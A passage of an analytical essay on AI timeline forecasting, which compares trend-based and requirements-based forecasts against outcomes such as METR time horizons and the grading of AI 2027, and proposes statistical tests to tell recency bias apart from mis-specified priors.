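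The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. This result gives only limited support to extrapolation, because the 38 questions also covered energy and weapons, and many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

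The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. Correctly forecasting a test score in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that someone's forecasts for the rest of the century are right.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

Other early forecasts of AI test scores were also too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated results on tests such as MATH, where the actual scores were near the top of the range they had thought possible. In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that the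 language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

Whether forecasts are too high or too low depends partly on what people forecast. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an AI tournament on Metaculus that offered money for accuracy. Forecasters underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computation and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, the economic indicators.

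Forecasts can look accurate overall when they are judged on a broader list of questions. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, including writing high-school essays and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed the answers after ChatGPT's release, judged that overall the researchers had got the pace about right.

Tests probably exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. Researchers usually design a test around things AI does badly, and companies then work to raise their scores on it. Progress is likely to be faster on such a test than on a task that nobody has singled out, so a forecaster who is right about AI in general could still predict scores that are too low on most tests.

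### The tournament's forecasts in Cotra's model

Some of the 2022 questions matched inputs to Cotra's model, such as the cost of the most expensive training run. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left Cotra's training requirement unchanged.

| | Cotra's inputs, 2020 | Tournament inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough computation by 2030 | About 8% | About 3% |
| By 2050 | About 46% | About 20% |
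| By 2100 | About 78% | About 61% |
| Median year | About 2050 | About 2080 |

The requirement is the same in both columns, so the thirty-year difference comes entirely from growth rates and starting levels, with spending accounting for the largest part. The participants' median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was already too low when they made it, because GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, had cost an estimated $50 million. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasts put the most expensive run of 2025 at about $70 million and assumed that spending would take more than six years to double after that. The computation used in the largest runs has in fact been growing four- to fivefold a year.

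The tournament's inputs were less accurate than Cotra's, although its participants had two more years of data. She had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which was more than the known models of the time cost but closer to the actual trend than the tournament's forecast. The tournament's forecast for algorithms may have been more accurate than hers, but not by enough to make up for the slow growth in spending it predicted.

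The 2080 date comes from extending the superforecasters' answers about 2024 and 2030 to 2100, and Hadshar warns that it is not what they themselves believed. The question about algorithms concerned only image recognition. Asked directly, the same superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a later survey, however, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, on a definition that required cheap AI able to replace human labour.

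Despite these problems, the exercise is good evidence for one part of the second explanation. Growth rates alone can delay a requirements-based date by decades, and the rates responsible for most of this delay were too low. The exercise provides no evidence about Cotra's requirement. Epoch AI later built a similar model, the Direct Approach, which estimates the requirement from how language models improve with scale. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 using the model's default inputs, which extend historical trends using newer data.

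### People who expected fast progress in 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024, most of whom found it on X or in an AI newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If recency bias strongly affects people with early timelines, this group should have overestimated progress.

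| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
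| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some of the accuracy came from good timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A rise to 40% was much easier to foresee from 24% than from 2%.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, mostly because participants underestimated growth. Many expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey also gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, threefold growth would have given only about $19 billion.

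Cotra came third out of the 421. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly every test and far too low on revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. For the end of 2026, she predicted revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies and a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be about 40 hours, too long for METR to measure accurately. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week already matches that upper figure.

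Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast test results slightly more accurately than the rest, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still have a late timeline, because they think tests are a poor guide to real work. Lifland and Erdil differ in this way. An accurate test forecast therefore supports Lifland's view of the trend without refuting Erdil's view of how much more is needed beyond it.

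### Todd's scoring of forecasts since early 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing panel, which he joined in August 2025. The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

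| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% |
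| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Todd says formally confirming the solution could take several years, but he notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

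Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave, and two were much too slow. One of the three, $225 billion of revenue for leading AI companies at the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He also made looser predictions in March 2025. He judges about three of these to be on track and three or four too slow.

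The score has an important bias because Todd compiled it in October 2026. If AI reaches 94% in September, a forecast of 32% by December is already wrong, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. An early count therefore includes more of the forecasts that were too low than of those that were too high. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had already argued publicly for early timelines. These biases make the claim about "almost everyone" less certain, but they can't explain errors as large as those in mathematics.

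The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar error on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

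That score came from only 15 problems, so each one is worth almost seven percentage points. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The score of a model with a true success rate of 33% would typically vary by about 12 points on a random set of 15 problems. The forecast was too low, but one result on such a small set can't show by how much.

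Todd attributes some of his forecasting errors to giving recent progress too little weight, the opposite of recency bias. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something about halfway between the recent trend and the older one. AI stayed on the faster trend, so giving the recent data less weight, as critics of trend-based forecasts recommend, made his forecasts worse over this period. He also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings and may take about the same time. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

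METR's 80% horizon shows how much the weighting mattered. It was 15 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months, the long-run pace, would have taken it to about 50 minutes a year later. Doubling every four and a half months, the recent pace that *AI 2027* had used, would have taken it to about an hour and a half. The best actual figure was about an hour and a half when the institute's panel began its survey in April 2026, and it reached three hours within the month. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the recent trend was clearly the better guide.

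### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the clearest example of a forecast that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of actual events with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction, and finds that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The graders averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders rejected these higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computation, which has grown mostly on schedule, and they are less certain about what a given amount of computation can achieve. That is a good reason to group the predictions, but the choice of method can change the grade by almost 20 points.

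The individual results vary even more. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The time horizons METR measured grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model's central path to an early superhuman coder, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph the authors had published.

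Coding uplift also got a low grade, partly because the AI Futures Project's starting estimate was too high. The group explained in a reply to a reader that it had published the scenario before METR found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Its estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had grown during the year, but from a lower level than the scenario assumed, so the error was more in the starting point than in the trend.

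By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the overall grade to 70 to 90%. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computation and staff to slow. At 70 to 90% of the pace, and without any slowdown, AI would reach superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029.

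A grade below 100% doesn't show that the authors' timelines were too early, because their medians were later than the scenario. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied about 39 months, or 59% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's median of 2030 implied about 63 months, or 37%. Even the first grade of 65% was therefore slightly ahead of the pace implied by Kokotajlo's median and far ahead of that implied by Lifland's. This comparison assumes that every stage of the scenario lengthens by the same proportion, but both men expected progress to accelerate near the end, so events could still fall behind their medians.

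The authors graded predictions they had chosen themselves, and some grades depend on their own estimates of quantities that companies keep secret. The results are still useful because they published the predictions in advance. The grades suggest that a scenario built on the fastest recent trends was moderately too fast, as we would expect from recency bias, but that the authors' own median forecasts have not so far been too early.

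### Cost trends in other technologies

All these AI forecasts come from years in which progress sped up. When progress accelerates, forecasters who extend the old trend predict too little, and those who give the newest data the most weight usually do best. If progress slows, giving the newest data the most weight will lead forecasters to predict too much. The scores are therefore evidence against recency bias as the main cause of error since 2022, but they can't show how accurate trend-based forecasts would be in a slowdown.

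Other technologies have longer histories, so researchers can make hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date and are then compared with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* They assumed that each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own average rate, with random variation that can carry over from one year to the next. They used this model to derive how large the forecast errors should be, and found that a single formula described the errors well for many technologies and forecasting periods.

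If the variation in each year is independent, the formula is short:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ² / m)

Here K is the typical size of a year's random variation on a logarithmic scale, τ is how many years ahead the forecast is, and m is how many years of data it uses. The first term comes from random variation in future years, and the second from error in the estimated growth rate. Using fewer years of data increases only the second term.

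If AI's time horizon followed this pattern, with random variation of half a doubling a year, a four-year forecast would typically be wrong by 1.3 doublings when based on seven years of data and by 1.7 when based on two. At three doublings a year, those errors equal about five and seven months. The errors would be equally likely in either direction, so relying on recent data would make the date less certain but not systematically earlier. The real errors could be much larger, because the formula assumes that the average growth rate never changes.

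An earlier set of hindcasts, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), compared Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily over time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 per year of the forecast, so doubling the forecasting period quadrupled the logarithmic error. If the logarithms are base ten, the typical forecast was wrong by about 15% after ten years and by a factor of 1.8 after twenty. These errors are small compared with the disagreement over AI's training requirement, which spans many orders of magnitude.

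Trend models have also done well against expert judgement. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast against the actual costs of energy technologies in 2019. The models generally came closer than the experts, and both usually underestimated how far costs would fall. This is evidence against the idea that extrapolation tends to exaggerate progress. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic, but those came from people's judgement, not a trend model.

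The price of computation is a cost curve of this kind, so the hindcasts support extrapolating it in requirements-based forecasts such as Cotra's. They are less relevant to time horizons. METR has only seven years of data and has to add new kinds of task as AI improves, whereas cost researchers track the price of much the same product for decades. Unlike solar panels, AI also increasingly helps researchers build its successor, which could make the growth of time horizons less stable. And nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for AGI, while forecasters can calculate the price at which solar power becomes cheaper than coal.

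## How to test which explanation holds

Recency bias and mis-specified priors should produce different patterns of error and revision.

| What to check | If recency bias is the cause | If mis-specified priors are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Dates too early after fast periods, too late after slow ones | Errors in the same direction for years, whatever the recent pace |
| Revisions | Often reverse | Keep going the same way |
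| Hindcasts | Trends fitted to longer periods predict better | Correcting the starting assumptions helps more than lengthening the period |
| Both methods with corrected inputs | Still disagree after fast periods | Give similar dates |

Both explanations may hold at once. Trend-based forecasters might overreact to each new model while requirements-based forecasters start from dates that are decades too late. The average forecast would then move in one direction over the years, with some reversals.

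A run of errors in one direction can also come from a single surprise. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, earlier forecasts for 2025 became too low at the same time, however well they had been made. A convincing test therefore needs errors from several separate surprises.

### Both methods at the same past dates

In a crossed comparison, a researcher runs both methods on the same target with the same data, and changes one ingredient at a time:

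1. Choose several past dates, such as the end of each year from 2020 to 2025, and collect only the data that forecasters had by then.
2. Choose one target for both methods.
3. Estimate the distance to the target twice, once from theory and once from what AI could do at the time.
4. Estimate the speed twice, once from the growth rates that requirements-based forecasters were assuming and once from the latest measurements.
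5. Calculate a date from each of the four combinations.

If the dates move close together when the researcher changes only the speed, the error was in the growth rates. If they stay apart until the researcher also changes the distance, the methods assume different requirements. Repeating the exercise at each past date also tests for recency bias, because a biased forecaster's dates should move earlier after a fast year and later after a slow one.

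Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model is close to this design. It covers the four combinations and gives dates from late 2028 to 2040. But Crox ran it only once, in 2025, and chose the lower requirement after seeing what the AI models of 2024 could do.

The researcher can check the accuracy of the dates only for a target that AI has already reached, such as a 50% time horizon of eight hours. In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour, so the target was three doublings away. The long-run pace of seven months per doubling gives November 2026. The faster pace that METR tentatively suggested at the time, three to five months, gives November 2025 to May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, so the faster pace gave the better forecast.

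The theoretical half of the comparison is harder. Cotra's anchors give the computation required for AI that can do what a whole brain can do, but not for AI that can do a day's programming. Davidson's model gives a requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks, but economists would have to agree on when AI had reached that share. Someone could derive a requirement for the eight-hour target now, but they would already know roughly which models had met it.

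Forecasts published at the time don't have this problem, but they seldom kept the same target. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, lists Cotra's 2022 probabilities for transformative AI as about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. Both probabilities rose, as we would expect if the prior was mis-specified. But she had also lowered the bar for transformative AI, which alone would have required her to raise them.

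### Hindcasts from data periods of different length

A researcher can test whether trend-based forecasters use too short a period by going back to a past date, fitting separate lines to the previous one, two and four years of data, and extending each line by 6, 12 and 24 months. The researcher then moves the starting date forward by a few months and repeats the process. The researcher should record the direction of each error as well as its size. If recency bias is the explanation, short periods should give errors in both directions and longer periods should give smaller errors.

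Epoch AI ran a similar test in its study of whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set, scored their predictions of the later part, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. It measured errors up to 12 months ahead and used the error at six months as the main score. On three of its four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. A single line did best on the fourth measure, a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

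These results favour recent data, because a forecaster who averaged the two lines would have predicted too little progress. But the test compared curves of different shapes, and the question about recency bias is how long a period of data to use. Someone forecasting in early 2024 also wouldn't have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models, which OpenAI had not yet released. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

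Epoch AI's list of scores on its Capabilities Index allows a rough version of the missing comparison. Each forecast below starts from the best score at a given date and assumes that the best score will keep rising for another year at the same pace as over some earlier period.

| Forecast made at the end of | From the last 6 months | From the last 12 months | From all data since March 2023 | Actual best score a year later |
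|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 137.6 | 133.8 | 132.9 | 147.5 |
| December 2024 | 168.0 | 159.2 | 151.8 | 155.1 |
| June 2025 | 157.2 | 165.0 | 156.8 | 162.5 |

The forecasts from six months of data are too low, then much too high, then too low again, as recency bias predicts. The worst is off by 13 points, almost a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The forecasts from all the data are too low every time, as expected when a forecaster assumes an outdated growth rate. They are too low because they include the year after GPT-4, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points.

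On average, the forecasts miss by 9.4 points when they use six months of data, 6.8 with twelve months and 7.8 with all the data. For forecasts six months ahead, the average misses are 6.5, 5.1 and 4.8, so using all the data does slightly better than using twelve months. Only the June 2024 forecasts are old enough to score after 24 months, and all three are at least 17 points too low.

Three starting dates are too few to settle the question, especially since the forecasts overlap. The calculation also uses only the first and last score in each period, so it is sensitive to when companies release models. OpenAI released o1 two weeks before the end of December 2024, and without it the six-month forecast for that date would have been about 150 instead of 168. Still, the exercise suggests that six months is too short a period, and that using a longer one doesn't always improve the forecast.

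It also uses scores that forecasters didn't have. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in, so the scores of 2024 models differ somewhat between a 2026 list and an earlier one. Economists deal with the same problem by keeping the first published version of each statistic. In AI the differences can be large. When METR changed its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the measured horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%.

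| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A hindcast based on the new figures would therefore use a faster trend than forecasters could have seen in 2025.

Short periods also magnify measurement errors that affect the newest models most. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one such error, which had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter, or about a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less. An error of that size at the end of a one-year trend adds about 0.3 doublings a year to the slope, compared with less than 0.05 for a seven-year trend.

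Checking how well a curve fits past data can't replace a hindcast, because curves that fit about equally well can give very different forecasts. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results, which all fit about equally well. A plain exponential reaches a horizon of one month around September 2028 and one of 125 years in mid-2032. An accelerating curve reaches the same horizons in November 2027 and December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reaches either.

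These forecasts will be testable fairly soon. The exponential forecast's 95% range for the one-month horizon starts in March 2028, so reaching that horizon earlier would count against the forecast. But the analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exact, which makes its ranges too narrow.

### Regressing errors on revisions

Economists have two ways to find out from a forecaster's revisions whether they overreact. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko compare each revision with the error that remains after it:

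outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error

The number b shows whether revisions predict errors. If b is zero, they don't, and the forecaster has reacted correctly on average. If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision than the revised forecast, so the forecaster revised too little. If b is negative, the forecaster revised too much.

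Suppose someone raises a forecast of a test score from 40 to 55 and the actual score is 50. The revision is +15 and the error is −5, which on its own suggests a b of −1/3. The news justified a rise of 10 points, so the forecaster's rise of 15 was an overreaction of 50%.

The signs have the same meaning when the forecast is an arrival date. If a forecaster moves a date from 2035 to 2032 and the system arrives in 2030, the revision is −3 and the error is −2. Their ratio is positive, so the forecaster reacted too little. Recency bias would make b negative, whereas correcting a far-too-late prior too slowly would make it positive.

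In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran this regression on 22 series of professional forecasts of quantities such as GDP, inflation and interest rates. They found that b was usually negative for individual forecasters but usually positive for the average forecast. Averaging can hide individual forecasters' overreaction, so a test for recency bias in AI forecasting needs each person's forecasts rather than the Metaculus median.

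Bordalo and colleagues also found that forecasters overreact less when changes in a series last longer. A researcher should therefore run the test separately on the level of AI ability and on its growth rate, since changes in the growth rate may fade.

The main difficulty is a shortage of data. Bordalo and colleagues used only forecasters with at least ten observations, and half of the panel members stayed for at least 16 quarters. Kokotajlo and Lifland have published five sets of dates since April 2025, for three different milestones. AI has reached none of those milestones, so the errors in the forecasts are still unknown.

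Researchers could measure errors sooner in forecasts of yearly test scores and time horizons. But if 300 experts forecast METR's time horizon for the same December, a single unexpected model would make most of them wrong in the same direction, so their 300 errors would provide little more evidence than one.

The value of b may also change over time. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, found that b was unstable in individual inflation forecasts, and that none of the eight theories they examined could explain how it changed. Even if b is positive from 2022 to 2026, the same forecasters may not underreact after that.

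### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a second test of revisions, which works before anyone knows the outcome. People who learn from evidence should become more certain as they change their minds, so someone who keeps making large revisions without becoming more certain is probably making a mistake.

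The test applies to the probability p of an event that will either happen or not, such as AGI by 2035. Movement is the sum of the squares of all the changes in p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who starts with the right probability and uses evidence correctly,

expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The reason is clearest for a single revision, from p to q. With a little algebra,

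movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

A good forecaster can't predict whether the next revision will be up or down, so p − q averages zero and the whole expression does too.

In an invented example, a forecaster's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.3, back to 0.5, and then to 0.7. Each change is 0.2, so the movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. Uncertainty falls from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, a reduction of 0.04. The forecaster has moved three times as much as that reduction would justify.

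One series proves little, because the rule applies to averages and a good forecaster will sometimes receive conflicting evidence. In the invented series, the whole excess of 0.08 comes from one step, the return from 0.3 to 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that a single series that starts at 50% would need movement of about 2 to show a mistake with 95% confidence. They suspect that 1.3 would be enough, but even that would take more than 30 changes of 0.2. For a collection of series, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 25 series like the invented one.

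Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the forecasts was 20% higher than the reduction in uncertainty. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed very rapid price changes.

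Excess movement is consistent with recency bias, but a mis-specified prior can produce it too. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 0.1 and raises it by 0.1 in each of the next four years. The movement is only 0.04, but uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the excess is 0.20. That is more than twice the excess in the invented series, even though this forecaster never reverses direction. The test therefore also requires checking whether successive revisions tend to reverse or continue. For Metaculus forecasts in general, *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* suggests checking whether one day's change is correlated with the next day's.

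Recency bias can mean giving an earlier view too little weight or reading too much into new evidence. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, both errors make people change their views too much, but the first leaves them too uncertain and the second makes them too certain. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that people who underweight their earlier views can keep following the latest evidence without ever settling on an answer. A researcher could tell the two errors apart by checking how often outcomes fall within forecasters' stated ranges, which would be too wide under the first error and too narrow under the second.

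This test needs the whole distribution of dates, because for a forecast of a quantity, the expected movement of the mean equals the expected reduction in variance. Most forecasters publish only a median year. If a distribution has a standard deviation of 20 years, its variance is 400. A three-year revision adds only 9 to movement, so even dozens of reversals of that size wouldn't show a mistake. Anyone who thinks AGI may never arrive has no mean date, so for them the test works only on questions such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035.

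A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily rise in a particular year. If the evidence pointed to later dates, the forecast would extend into years when computation and staff grow more slowly, so it would cover a wider range of dates. A rise in uncertainty after one disappointing year is therefore not a sign of bias.

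### A randomised experiment

Hindcasts and revisions can show that forecasters made errors, but they can't show which evidence caused those errors, because forecasters choose what to read. An experiment could show this by having the researcher choose what forecasters read.

Participants would first give a probability distribution for the date of one clearly defined milestone. The researcher would then assign them at random to three groups. The first group would read a summary of trend data and then a summary of the theoretical requirements, giving a new forecast after each. The second would do the same in the opposite order. The third would read both summaries together and then give a new forecast.

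By the end, everyone has read the same evidence, so both groups should give the same forecast on average. If those who read the trend data last give earlier dates than those who read it first, people are giving too much weight to whatever they read most recently. The forecasts made after the first summary measure how strongly each kind of evidence moves people.

The order of reading is only a stand-in for the age of the data. To test recency bias directly, the researcher could also vary the trend summary, showing some participants a chart of the past two years and others a chart of the past seven. Adding unlabeled charts of older technologies would help, because the researcher knows how those trends continued and can score the answers.

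A similar change would test for mis-specified priors. Half the participants could receive Cotra's original growth rates and the other half the measured ones. In the earlier example with a medium-horizon requirement, correcting the growth rates moves the date from 2044 to 2032. If the two groups' dates differ by about that much, assumed growth rates explain much of the disagreement. If the dates hardly differ, participants are probably choosing them on other grounds and using the calculation as support.

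*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment on how people revise beliefs in general, in which they overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The same pattern appeared in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters behave this way, they will read too much into one new model's score and too little into years of steady growth, and both explanations will be true of the same people.

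Because of this result, the researcher should also include weak and strong versions of each summary. Otherwise, if the trend summary contains stronger evidence than the requirements summary, participants may underreact to it just because the evidence is stronger.

The experiment would need many participants because people disagree so much about AI. Suppose their estimates of the years remaining typically differ from the middle estimate by a factor of 2.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between two groups, the researcher would need about 300 people in each. Comparing each person's forecasts before and after reading would reduce that number. Everyone should also answer the same question in the same form, since surveys of AI researchers have shown that wording alone can change the forecast date by many years.

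Probably fewer than 900 people in the world build quantitative models of AI timelines, so most participants would be ordinary experts or members of the public. Their mistakes might differ from those of Cotra or Lifland, who work with formulas and explain their inputs.

### Few trends and saturated tests

AI researchers have many measures of progress but few independent ones. METR reports similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though the time horizons differ widely between fields. All of these trends come from the same few companies' models, so one new training method can change all of them at once. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they are closer to one example of acceleration than three.

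The tests also need periods of slow progress, which would be the most useful for telling the explanations apart, but there have been few since 2022. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizons would probably return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of companies' computation. The reports of late 2026 showed no sign of this.

AI also becomes too capable for the tests that researchers use to measure it. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that a chart of test scores from 2013 might have helped someone predict speech recognition in 2015, but would not have helped them predict the rapid improvement in reading comprehension after 2016. Researchers can't extrapolate scores on tests hard enough for future AI until those tests exist.

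A saturated test can make trend-based forecasts look worse than they were. If METR can say only that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, a researcher might record it as 16 hours or leave the model out. Either choice removes some of the fastest progress from the results used to judge the forecast. A correct forecast of 30 hours might then look too high.

A test of the two explanations should report the average outcome minus the average forecast as well as a Brier score, because a Brier score measures accuracy but doesn't show the direction of the error. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* uses Brier scores for 41 questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 30% to an event that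 happens gets 0.49, and so does someone who gives 70% to an event that doesn't.

### Parameters chosen with the answer in view

A researcher who runs a hindcast in 2026 knows how fast AI progressed after 2022. Because several inputs are uncertain, the researcher can easily pick values that would have given an accurate forecast and believe that a sensible person would have picked them at the time.

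Present-day forecasts have a similar problem, and the AI Futures Project has admitted this about its own. If the same person set the inputs for every method, agreement between the methods is weak evidence that the prior has been corrected.

The usual remedy is to publish the rules before running the calculation. For a hindcast, a researcher could commit to using only growth rates published by each past date and to reporting every data period tried. For new forecasts, different people could estimate the growth rates, the requirement and the threshold without seeing each other's numbers or the resulting date.

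A reader of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model asked whether anyone could test it before an automated coder arrived or 2031 ended, and wanted small, checkable predictions under each forecaster's name. Quarterly forecasts of time horizons, revenue and index scores would meet that request and provide the data for the revision tests.

### The effect of training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September after safety incidents, which makes many forecasts harder to score. For example, since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. If a company deliberately slows down, nobody can observe when a milestone would otherwise have arrived.

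Suppose a forecast gives January 2029 at full speed, companies pause for six months in total, and the system arrives in July 2029. If all progress stopped during the pause, the forecast was exactly right. If researchers kept making progress by other means and the pause caused no delay, the forecast was six months too early. The true error is somewhere between zero and six months. A single two-week pause is a minor problem, since at the recent pace it reduces progress by at most about an eighth of a doubling, but a six-month halt would reduce it by up to one and a half doublings.

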